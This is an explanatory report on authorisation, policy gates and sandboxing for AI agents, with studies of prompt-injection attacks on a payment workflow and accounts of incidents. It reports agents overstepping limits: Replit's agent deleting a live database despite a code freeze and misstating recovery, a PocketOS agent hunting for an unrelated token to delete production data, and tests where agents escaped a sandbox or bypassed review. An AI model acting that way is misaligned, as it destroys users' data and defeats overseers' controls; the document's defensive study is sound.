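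In August, NIST drew on these comments in a post on identity, arguing that organisations can already issue tightly scoped, audience-restricted tokens, although the standards will need to evolve for agents. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. These cover tokens in general and are the firmest of its recent publications on the subject. In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post on how companies should design such systems, which is advice and carries less weight than a finished guideline. The project is supposed to produce a practice guide with worked examples built in NIST's laboratories, but the guide was still listed as "planned" in the description of Galluzzo's November talk.

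The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, is the specification most likely to affect the wholesaler soon. Its July 2026 revision requires an agent's software to name the service a token is for, and that service to check that the token was issued for it. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids token passthrough. These rules would stop the malicious document-reading service from reusing the agent's token at another service that follows them.

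But a tool can support MCP without any of this. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), made authorisation optional, and Zuplo, a software vendor, still lists it as optional in its glossary of the July revision. Under the 2025 revision, tools that communicate with the agent through a direct local connection were also supposed to skip the token procedure and take their credentials from the computer's environment. In practice, those credentials can be a long-lived key in a settings file on the same laptop as the agent. Before connecting a tool, the wholesaler should therefore ask the tool's vendor whether it checks who a token is for and where it keeps its own credentials.

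## Checking and confining each action

A payment can be wrong even when the agent has a valid token for it. The authorisation server can identify which invoice the intake agent is working on, but it doesn't monitor what the agent does next. Some actions, such as opening a file on the agent's own server, need no token. A policy gate and a sandbox cover these gaps. The policy gate is a program outside the model that allows, refuses or refers each proposed action under written rules. The sandbox restricts the files, processes and network destinations the agent can reach.

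### Where a check can sit

Suppose a hidden instruction leads the intake agent to propose paying invoice 4417 into a fraudster's account. The wholesaler could try to stop the payment at five points.

| Where the check sits | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The whole conversation | Anything the model decides to do anyway |
| The framework that runs the tools | The tool's name and the format of the values | By default, whether the values are acceptable |
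| Policy gate | The tool, the exact values and the company's records | Actions that don't pass through the gate |
| The affected system | Its own records at the moment of the change | What the agent has done elsewhere |
| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections | What a permitted request means |

Agent frameworks may check less than people assume. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three products that connect models to tools: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent has, but by default none of them refuses a call because of the specific values in it. In a test with a simulated payment business, LangChain's normal code let a compromised agent replace the account that receives the money, because the new account number had the right format. Developers can add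 a check, so this is a weak default rather than a vulnerability in the usual sense.

Zhou and Zhang point out that checks in the operating system cover routes that a check on tool calls may miss. If the agent writes a script that opens its own network connection, no tool call describes that connection, but the operating system can still block it. However, traffic to the payment system is encrypted, so the operating system can't tell which bank account the agent has named. The wholesaler therefore needs checks at more than one level.

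### A rule for the invoice agent

A rule for the gate can be short:

```
allow propose_payment if
    the invoice is open, and nobody has proposed it before
    account = the supplier's account on file
    amount  = a number from 0.01 to 5,000
refuse everything else
```

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| £4,800 for invoice 4417, to the account on file | Allow | Every condition holds |
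| The same payment, to an account named in an email | Refuse | Wrong account |
| The same payment again an hour later | Refuse | Already proposed |
| £6,200 to the account on file | Refuse | Over the limit |
| Change the supplier's bank details | Refuse | No rule allows it |
| £4,800 for mixing bowls that never arrived | Allow | No condition mentions delivery |

The wholesaler would want the gate to refer the £6,200 payment to the manager instead of refusing it. Detecting that the bowls are missing would require another condition or another checker. The rule's last line, known as default deny, stops the agent from changing bank details even though nobody thought to forbid it. The gate should also fail closed, which means it refuses an action when a check is broken or gets no answer, for instance because the accounting system is down.

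A small mistake in a rule can let through requests that should be refused. Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, originally refused any amount greater than the ceiling. It therefore let through "not a number", a special value that computers use for failed calculations and that is neither greater nor smaller than anything else. The current version requires the amount to lie within a range, as the wholesaler's rule does. It refused all 48 prepared attempts to get round it, and all 29 unauthorised requests from a model that was given the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate requests, but ten are too few to show how often it would interrupt real work.

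The gate can run inside the agent's program, beside it on the same machine, or on a central server. Mellafe Zuvic regards all three as equally secure if every call with real effects passes through the gate and the model cannot influence the rules. Those conditions are easier to meet on a central server, since an agent that can run commands may be able to edit a gate installed in its own folder.

A gate must also check who sent each request. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gate on a separate machine that checks the sender's identity with every message. In five of nine test scenarios, someone impersonated the agent's owner, and a rule that checked only the values in a request could not distinguish the impersonator's requests from the owner's.

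Even the best current models may still need a gate for this. *aiAuthZ* tested two 2026 models on banking tasks with planted instructions, and none of the attacks succeeded even without a gate. But there were only 20 attempts per model and setting, so the true rate could be as high as 14%. The models also made seven calls that served the attacker, and the gate blocked them all. Mellafe Zuvic reports a wider set of tests, in which the planted text presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the task. Fifteen flagship models attempted the action 19% of the time on average, and twelve cheaper models 60%. A company that processes thousands of invoices will probably be tempted to use the cheaper models.

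### Rules that change with the task

The wholesaler can write its own rules because its agents do the same few jobs every day. A general office assistant may summarise emails in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon, and nobody can write a separate policy for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task.

Each rule in Progent specifies a tool and the values it may receive. The gate applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and refuses any call that no rule allows. When it refuses a call, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so repeating a bad request does not make approval more likely, though it might with a model reviewer.

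The model writes the first set of rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything untrusted, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. Write A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows. The gate accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

that is, if P′ allows nothing that P did not. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. If Anna asks the assistant to pay invoice 4417, a change that limits payments to the supplier's account on file takes effect at once. A change that adds permission to send email needs approval, even if a hidden instruction has convinced the model that the task requires it.

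Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

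These results came from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore came from the model-written rules and default deny, not from the solver's guarantee. 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first set of rules stayed fixed for the whole task, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so that review need not take long. The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, both as the agent and to write the rules.

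Mellafe Zuvic would reject this design, because no part of ScopeGate's policy may come from a model. A model that misunderstands Anna's request can write rules that are too broad, even with no attacker involved. The stricter view seems right for payments, since the wholesaler can write the few rules it needs itself. For a general assistant, rules that a model writes and a program enforces are better than none.

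In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) also object to letting a model choose permissions, and calculate them instead. Services such as Gmail already group their operations into scopes, the permissions an app requests when someone connects it. MiniScope works out which scopes contain which others, then finds the set that covers the agent's plan with the smallest total number of allowed operations. The user approves that set once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and attaches them only to calls that the approved scopes permit.

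Choosing the smallest set of permissions is difficult because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through more than one route in the hierarchy of scopes. When Zhu and colleagues used leading models instead of MiniScope to choose the set, the models succeeded 70% to 83% of the time. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the time a task took. The same method showed that six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude requested more access than their listed functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector listed only reading functions but requested permission to change and delete messages. These findings date from 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

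Which set of permissions is smallest depends on how size is measured. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope picks the set with a cost model and doesn't discuss whether the answer is unique. If size were the number of operations, a scope with three operations, one of which deletes mail, would be smaller than a scope with ten operations that read mail, though many owners would choose the second. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute a different measure.

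*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which least privilege applies, including which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, and what values the agent passes to it. MiniScope controls groups of operations, so an agent allowed to send messages can send one to anybody, while Progent can limit the recipient. At the wholesaler, MiniScope would control whether the intake agent may propose payments, and Progent would limit which ones it may propose.

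### Four roles around a privileged agent

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a September 2026 study by the independent researcher Qishuai Jing, tests a gate together with most of the other safeguards described so far. Jing assumes that the agent is the adversary, whether because of a hidden instruction or for some other reason, and that it can request any action on a Windows computer.

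The system uses the same four roles as before: planner, policy gate, executor and auditor. The gate applies a file of 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means a person must approve the action before a time limit. The executor checks the approval again before acting. The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the log.

The agent can submit an action as an ordinary command or as a typed request, which has separate fields for the operation, the file's full path and any other values. The operation is chosen from a fixed list, so a deletion is always labelled as one. This makes typed requests easier to judge than commands, where the same deletion can be written in many ways and a gate that searches for dangerous phrases will miss some of them.

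An approval covers the exact content that will run. When the gate approves a file, it records a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and changing a single character changes the fingerprint. The executor recomputes the fingerprint just before running the file and refuses if it differs from the recorded one. Suppose the wholesaler's manager approves a file of 60 payments and the agent then alters one account number. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the executor refuses to run the file. Each approval also works only once, so if the original file runs and the agent submits it again the next day, the executor refuses it.

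Eisenach and colleagues apply the same idea to build scripts. An agent may edit a script, but a person's approval is tied to a fingerprint of the text they read, so any edit cancels it.

### Results on 313 cases

Jing finalised the 313 test cases before running any version of the system. They were 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attempts to misuse or alter something after approval, and 32 cases in which something was deliberately broken. Jing then ran eight versions of the system, from one with no checks to the full design, each on the cases it could accept. The table shows the five versions that are directly comparable.

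| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 100% |
| Gate that reads the text of commands | 43.6% | 100% |
| All four roles, with typed requests as well | 30.8% | 100% |
| The same, plus a check of the file just before it runs | 30.8% | 100% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

These rates of "effective" attack success exclude five disguised commands that could not have run on any system, so stopping them does not count in the gate's favour. The full design permitted nine of the remaining 117 attacks. A version that accepted only typed requests permitted 22.2%, but only 18 of the attacks could take that form.

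Checking the file just before it runs addresses misuse after approval, so it made no difference to disguised attacks. Among the 31 cases of misuse after approval, it raised the share that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

The 7.7% figure covers only disguised attacks. For openly dangerous operations, the study reports a "false allow" rate of 23.0% for the full design, equivalent to 17 of the 74. Part of the reason may be that Jing counts "ask" as permission in the headline figures, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve its own request. A company should do better if a person reads each request before answering it.

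### What the sandbox contributed

Adding the sandbox reduced the rate from 30.8% to 7.7%, a difference of 27 of the 117 attacks. This is one of the study's clearest comparisons because the two versions were otherwise identical. A company that copied the four roles but left out the sandbox would probably see a rate closer to 30.8%.

However, the 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The agreement with 7.7% is largely a coincidence, since the five commands the model predicted would succeed were not the five that did. Three of the five only deleted files in the agent's own work folder, and leftover test files spoiled the result of another. The remaining command escaped the sandbox and deleted a decoy file on another drive without any warning. It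 could do this because the sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside the work folder but blocked deletion only on the drive that contained the folder.

In a separate comparison of 88 commands with the real sandbox on and off, 45 ran only when it was off, and none ran only when it was on. In an early run of this test without the sandbox, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

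The sandbox also caused the interruptions to normal work. A model of the sandbox blocked 11 of the 54 normal tasks (20.4%). Five of those only read files, which the real sandbox permits, so the corrected rate of false denials is six in 54, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The gate blocked no normal tasks, but it allowed work in folders where the sandbox did not, so an agent could get permission for a task and then fail to complete it. An administrator could avoid much of this by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of folders.

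### Four defects that only running the tests revealed

Reviewing the design had not revealed any of these faults. One was a programming error that made two kinds of typed request fail every time. The gate reported each failure as a refusal, so the system looked stricter than it was.

An early version fingerprinted the request but not the file, so an agent could get a harmless file approved and replace it before it ran. In two of seven such tests, the replacement deleted a decoy file. After the fault was fixed, none of the seven replacement files ran. Approvals could also be reused at first, which went unnoticed because a second use looked like an ordinary permitted action in the log. Only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval failed, compared with 100% after each approval was limited to a single use.

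The last fault was that the log lost records when several programs wrote to it at the same moment. It lost 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. The log had been complete in the main tests, which ran one case at a time. Making each program wait its turn reduced the loss to zero, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. The wholesaler's agents would all write to one log at the end of the month, when an auditor most needs it to be complete.

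Long logs also slowed the system. Finding the oldest record among 50,000 took 676 milliseconds at first and 228 after a correction. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would fill a log of that size within a month or two.

### Models that were only told to ask

Jing also tested the simplest alternative, telling the model to get explicit approval before doing anything dangerous. The three models whose repeated judgements often disagreed permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations (349 of 447 readable answers) when given only this instruction. The next table compares each model's majority answer over five runs of each case with the full design.

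| System | Disguised attacks permitted | Normal tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to seek approval | 89.8% (53 of 59) | 3.3% (1 of 30) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, told to seek approval | 94.9% (56 of 59) | 0% (0 of 30) |
| GPT-6 Astra, told to seek approval | 100% (59 of 59) | 0% (0 of 30) |
| Four roles and the sandbox | 7.7% (9 of 117) | 11.1% (6 of 54) |

The same way of counting overstates how often the models went ahead without asking, because a model that followed its instructions and asked for confirmation still counts as having permitted the action. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of all its answers and never refused outright. The figures therefore show what happens when nobody is there to say no after a model asks.

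Even so, the instruction was not a substitute for a gate. The gate also uses no model, so its decisions incur no model fees, whereas the models' decisions cost 22 cents each on average.

The comparison between the models and the full design is approximate, because they faced different samples of cases. All the tests ran on one computer with one version of Windows, and one person wrote the system, the attacks and the rules. Jing did not test agents that work together to defeat the controls, which matters for a company with several agents. The study also does not measure how often a person would agree to loosen the sandbox when an agent asks. It gives good evidence that these layers stop different things, but its percentages will not apply directly to an accounts department.

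### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can cover the right content and still be wrong by the time the action happens. Suppose the manager approves a payment at 10 a.m. for the 5 p.m. bank run. At 2 p.m., the finance manager suspends the supplier for suspected fraud. The file hasn't changed and nobody has used the approval, so both of the executor's checks pass.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that numbers each state of an agent's authority, so that an approval can be rejected if the authority has changed since it was given. In the paper's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. The market becomes unstable, the system reduces the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the last program before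 the market rejects it because its version number is out of date. The agent then has to ask again under the new limit. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

The wholesaler needs a simpler check. Just before sending the money, the payment system can confirm again that the supplier is active and that the account is still the one on file. This check belongs in the payment system because a gate that ran seven hours earlier could not have detected changes made since then. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) makes a similar point about Progent and MiniScope, both of which can permit a call after the evidence for it is out of date.

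### Confining the agent

The intake agent's sandbox could allow access to only one work folder and two connections, one to the gate and one to the model's supplier. The agent then could not read the old key in a configuration file elsewhere on the server, and a script it wrote could not send a price list to an unknown address. The sandbox's settings can also change between steps. In Eisenach and colleagues' system, a step that can read private source code has no network connection, and neither does any later step of the same plan.

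A sandbox is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, which usually includes a whole operating system. Alhindi cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in its only permitted exit, a program for downloading software packages. Alhindi's alternative uses seL4, an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines of code. Mathematical proofs show that seL4 keeps programs apart in certain configurations. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment and can contact only the agents and tools that the designer has connected to it. seL4 also identifies the calling agent to each tool, so an agent can't impersonate another in the log.

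On AgentDojo, this reduced successful attacks from 48% to 7% with no significant drop in completed tasks. It blocked 73% of attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's own code and not just the text it read. The connections are fixed before the system starts, so this suits a team with a fixed job, like the wholesaler's, but not an assistant whose tasks vary.

### Narrow access and interrupted work

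Every limit will sometimes stop legitimate work. If the gate and sandbox refused 11.1% of the wholesaler's 9,800 legitimate actions, staff would have to sort out about 1,090 refusals. Staff who spend their days doing that will ask for broader permissions, and will probably get them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed way to do this. The available figures are hard to compare. With Progent, 6% of policy changes needed approval. With MiniScope, simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Simulated users who chose "always allow" had little left to confirm after the first few requests, because the agent already had all the permissions it had asked for.

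A company should first remove interruptions that add no security, such as those caused by the mismatched folders in Jing's system. It then has to choose how broad to make the agent's permissions. Broader permissions mean fewer requests, but they let the agent do more damage if it is misled.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege as a way to ease this choice. An agent starts with little access and can get more without asking anyone, but it must give something up in exchange, and the extra access expires automatically.

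| Part | What it means | Possible setting for the intake agent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Access the agent always has | Read orders |
| Envelope | The most it can get unless its owner changes the policy | Enter invoices and propose payments |
| Ceiling | Operations and combinations that no budget can buy | Change suppliers' bank details |
| Lease | A grant of extra access that expires | Propose payments for 20 minutes |
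| Budget | Units that the agent spends while it has extra access, and that refill over time | Enough for a normal batch of invoices |

The agent sees how many units each action requires before it chooses what to do. If it runs out of units, it loses all its extra access. A request that requires more units than the agent has left goes to the owner.

Parkinson and colleagues work through the example of a coding agent that has to repair a program. Permission to read the code has a weight of 1 and permission to change it has a weight of 3. A multiplier makes access more expensive as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, in this case the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. If the session already has a share φ of those properties, the multiplier is

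1 / (1 − φ)

The agent has read public comments, which are untrusted text, so it starts with one of the three properties and a multiplier of 1.5. Reading the code comes to 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to change public code adds a second property and raises the multiplier to 3, so reading and changing code together come to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

An agent that asks for both permissions at once and keeps them for 20 minutes uses 12 × 20 = 240 units. A more careful agent could read for six minutes to find the fault, then add permission to make changes for another six. Because the second request comes soon after the first, it raises the rate slightly more than it otherwise would, to 14 units a minute. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. This agent can also change code for only six minutes instead of 20.

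The proposal has not yet been tested with real agents. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and they say it is an open question whether agents would respond to the prices. An agent might ignore them, or save units by leaving the task unfinished. They cite a test in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases, so agents' choices do have room to improve. A hidden instruction could also make an agent waste its budget, which would block legitimate work until the units refill.

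The limits on access would hold even if the agent ignored the prices, as long as it has no credentials that the system doesn't track. A budget limits how much extra access an agent has and for how long, but serious harm can happen in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend either forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval each time.

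## Failures that each kind of safeguard misses

Every safeguard misses some failures, and the wholesaler needs to know which ones. The table below sorts its safeguards into three groups. Rules and approvals determine who does what, which credentials people give to agents, and what a person must approve. The identity group consists of workload identities and scoped tokens. Action checks are the policy gate, the sandbox and the payment system's own checks.

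"Stops" means the safeguard prevents most cases if the company has set it up well. "Limits" means it catches some cases or reduces the damage, and "misses" means it makes little difference.

| Failure | Example at the wholesaler | Rules and approvals | Identity | Action checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | A thief copies the payment program's token | Limits | Stops | Limits |
| Injected instruction | Hidden text in an invoice asks for payment to another account | Limits | Limits | Stops |
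| Honest mistake within permission | The intake agent proposes paying for bowls that never arrived | Limits | Misses | Limits |
| Harmful combination of permitted steps | Two agents each pay a deposit that the company owes once | Misses | Misses | Limits |
| Wrong policy | The payment limit is £50,000 because somebody typed an extra zero | Limits | Misses | Misses |
| Administrator's shortcut | An administrator gives an agent her own key at month end | Misses | Limits | Limits |
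| Misled approver | The manager approves a payment on a screen that shows the wrong account | Misses | Misses | Limits |
| Two agents with the same fault | The intake and approval agents misread the same PDF | Misses | Misses | Limits |

### What rules and approvals miss

Reviews that come after an action cannot keep up with a fast agent. If an agent sends a payment every five seconds and a manager spends two minutes checking each one, 24 payments go out for every one she checks. Approval before the action avoids this problem, because each payment waits until the manager decides. Speed is also why rules about credentials only limit the harm from a stolen one. An expiry date and a named owner shorten the time a thief has, but the thief can still do a lot before anyone notices.

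Revoking an agent's access may not stop the harm immediately, because some services accept a revoked token until it expires. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a proof by Parakhin that limiting a token by number of operations rather than by time caps the damage however fast the agent works. An agent that makes two requests a second could make 1,200 requests with a token that has ten minutes left, but only five with a token valid for five operations.

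Rules also fail when people are in a hurry. A rule against giving an agent your own key can't physically prevent a rushed administrator from doing so at month end. Approvals also become less reliable when people receive hundreds of requests, because they stop reading them.

Credentials that nobody knows about are even harder to control, because nobody can set an expiry date for them or keep them out of an agent's reach. A company may also know that a key exists but be wrong about what it allows.

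Approvals work better when the approver checks something other than the agent's account of events. A clerk who phones a supplier to confirm new bank details will defeat most hidden instructions to change them, and one who looks for the delivery note will find that the bowls never came. Human approvers are also the only safeguard in the table that might notice a wrong policy, because software will apply a £50,000 limit even if it should have been £5,000.

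When different people approve the steps of a task, each usually sees only one step, so they can all decide sensibly and still let through a harmful combination of steps. An approver also cannot correct for wrong information on the screen she relies on. If the proposer and the approver are agents with the same fault, the approver will miss the errors that fault causes, but the log will still show an approval.

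### What identity misses

Identity controls work best against credential theft, because most thieves can do little with a narrowly scoped token tied to a private key. They only limit the damage from hidden instructions, because an agent misled by such instructions keeps the authority it already had.

If the company issues no long-lived keys, an administrator can't take the shortcut of pasting one into the agent's settings. She can still give the agent a broader role, though, and the authorisation server will then issue broader tokens.

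In the other five rows, the agent is who it claims to be and has permission for what it does. When the intake agent proposes paying for the missing bowls, the payment system can confirm that the request comes from that agent, is made on Anna's behalf, and carries a valid token for proposing payments, but these checks don't establish whether the bowls arrived.

A token can also omit restrictions that the policy contains. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice, and the written policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a token that permits sending mail. The mail service checks the token correctly, but would let the agent send anything to anybody.

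Identity controls miss harmful combinations of actions because each token is valid by itself. For example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A retry can also cause a duplicate purchase if the first request timed out but still went through.

An action check can limit duplicate purchases. The system reserves the item in one indivisible step before anyone buys it, and each purchase keeps the same identifier if an agent tries again. Duplicates can still occur because an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or switching tools, and the new request would not have the old identifier.

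Attackers can produce such combinations deliberately. Tallam cites a study of an attack in which a legitimate-looking request breaks down into harmless subtasks that together violate company policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. The scenarios were few and designed to test this weakness, but the result shows that checking each step separately can fail often.

### Failures that pass every check

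Zhou and Zhang distinguish writing down correctly what the user permits from enforcing what is written. Let E be the effects that the controls allow, P the effects that the written policy allows, and W the effects that the company actually wants to allow. A sound arrangement needs

E ⊆ P ⊆ W

Zhou and Zhang formalise the first part as E ⊆ P. A program can check this if the policy and the descriptions of each tool's effects are precise enough, and if the agent cannot bypass the controls. No program can check P ⊆ W, because the company has never written W down except in P.

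Suppose the wholesaler's matching program accepts any invoice within 10% of the order, to allow for delivery charges. A supplier that adds 9% to every bill turns a £4,400 order into a £4,796 invoice. The program accepts it, the approval agent sees a match, the token is valid, and the amount is below the £5,000 threshold for the manager's review. Every control has worked as intended. An auditor could find the overcharging by comparing a year's invoices with the orders, but only after the company has paid.

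A misled approver can defeat good controls in a similar way. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority* that two people can approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file the bank later receives. They work for ChainIT, which sells a system that ties each approval to a fingerprint of the whole transaction, much as Jing's ties it to a fingerprint of the file. This ensures that the payment sent is the one the approver saw. But if a fraudster had already changed the bank account in the supplier's record, the approver saw the fraudster's account, and the fingerprint will still match.

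A fixed program can catch a fault that two agents share, but only if someone wrote a rule for it. For the same reason, action checks limit honest mistakes but don't prevent all of them.

All of these checks depend on the action reaching them. Tallam cites a test of Claude Code's permission system in which 36.8% of the actions that changed something bypassed the reviewing model, because the agent made them by editing files. An administrator's shortcut also bypasses the checks if the key she hands over works directly at the bank, but if the key works only through the gate, the gate still applies its rules.

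### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

The companies involved in several incidents have published their own accounts of what went wrong, which can be compared with the table. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent made by Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted a live database containing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies, according to SaaStr.

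The agent could reach the live data because Replit used a single database for testing and for real customers, which SaaStr had not realised. The safeguard was a code freeze, during which nobody may change the software, but it existed only as an instruction to the agent. The instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, and SaaStr says that Replit's design offered no way to enforce the freeze. As in Jing's tests, instructions to the model did not replace a control outside it.

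A separate live database that the agent had no credential for would have prevented the deletion. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced one, and Replit's *Production Databases* now states that the agent cannot modify live data. However, if the agent removes a column from the test database, publishing the app removes it from the live one too. The person who clicks "publish" therefore approves the removal, but may not know about it.

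Nobody disputes the deletion, which Masad called unacceptable. It is less clear whether the agent tried to hide what it had done. It wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which SaaStr describes as concealment. But SaaStr also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, so it may simply have been wrong.

### The stray token at PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment. It was running in the coding tool Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The company's founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for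 a token that would let it do so, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the live database in nine seconds with one request.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. An inventory of credentials might not have helped, since Crane would have listed this one as a key for web addresses.

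Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions without a request, but it did so anyway. Railway also delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours so that customers could undo them. A deletion requested by a program took effect immediately, according to Abdelwahab in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

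Several measures could have prevented the loss. A sandbox could have kept the agent out of the unrelated file, and a token limited to the test environment would probably have failed on the live volume. Railway's 48-hour delay would have made the deletion reversible, and the company has since extended it to requests from programs.

The two companies disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Those limits control where a token works rather than what it can do. He describes granular permissions only for tokens used by outside apps that a user connects, so Crane may have had no simple way to create a token that could only change web addresses.

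In a widely discussed "confession", the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because language models can produce plausible but inaccurate explanations of their behaviour.

PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old backup, while its customers had no record of bookings for people arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data, Crane confirmed in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware.

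The incident belongs in two rows of the table because someone had stored a key that gave far more access than its purpose required, and the agent then made a mistake that the key permitted.

### AWS and Kiro, December 2025

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was down for 13 hours.

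Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It says the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It calls the interruption brief but does not say how long it lasted.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines did. Amazon says a role was misconfigured and the same thing could have happened with any tool. It does not say whether Kiro deleted the environment. An agent can make a bad choice while using a role that is too broad, in which case a wrong policy and a mistake within permission both contribute.

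Neither account lists everything the agent could access. The existing safeguard, the access role, failed because somebody had set it up wrongly. A correct role or a second person's approval of the change might have stopped the deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A reviewer may well spot a role that is too broad, but reviewing access does not check each action an agent then takes. Employees also told the newspaper about a second incident, involving another Amazon coding assistant, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

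An outage in Amazon's retail business in early 2026 is a clearer example of a misled person. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Controls on the agent's identity and permissions would not have prevented the outage, because the engineer was the one who acted. Amazon says this was the only one of several recent outages to involve AI tools, and that AI-written code caused none of them. However, Fortune (2026) notes that an internal document originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that CNBC reported that this reference was later removed.

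### The stolen Drift tokens, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat product from Salesloft. Its customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Thieves stole the tokens that made these connections work, without any agent misbehaving.

The thieves had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens there. Google's advisory on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that they exported data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, after the thieves had taken data from hundreds of organisations.

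The tokens gave access to customer accounts, user lists and support cases, and in a few cases to email. The thieves then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, warned that its support cases could contain access tokens. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. A company listing what Drift could access would probably have included support cases without considering the keys inside them.

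The table's "stops" entry for identity controls was too optimistic in this case. The connections used OAuth, the established standard, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, but the stolen tokens evidently worked for the thieves as well as for Drift. Tying each token to a private key would have helped only if Drift had kept the key out of reach of the thieves, who were already inside its systems.

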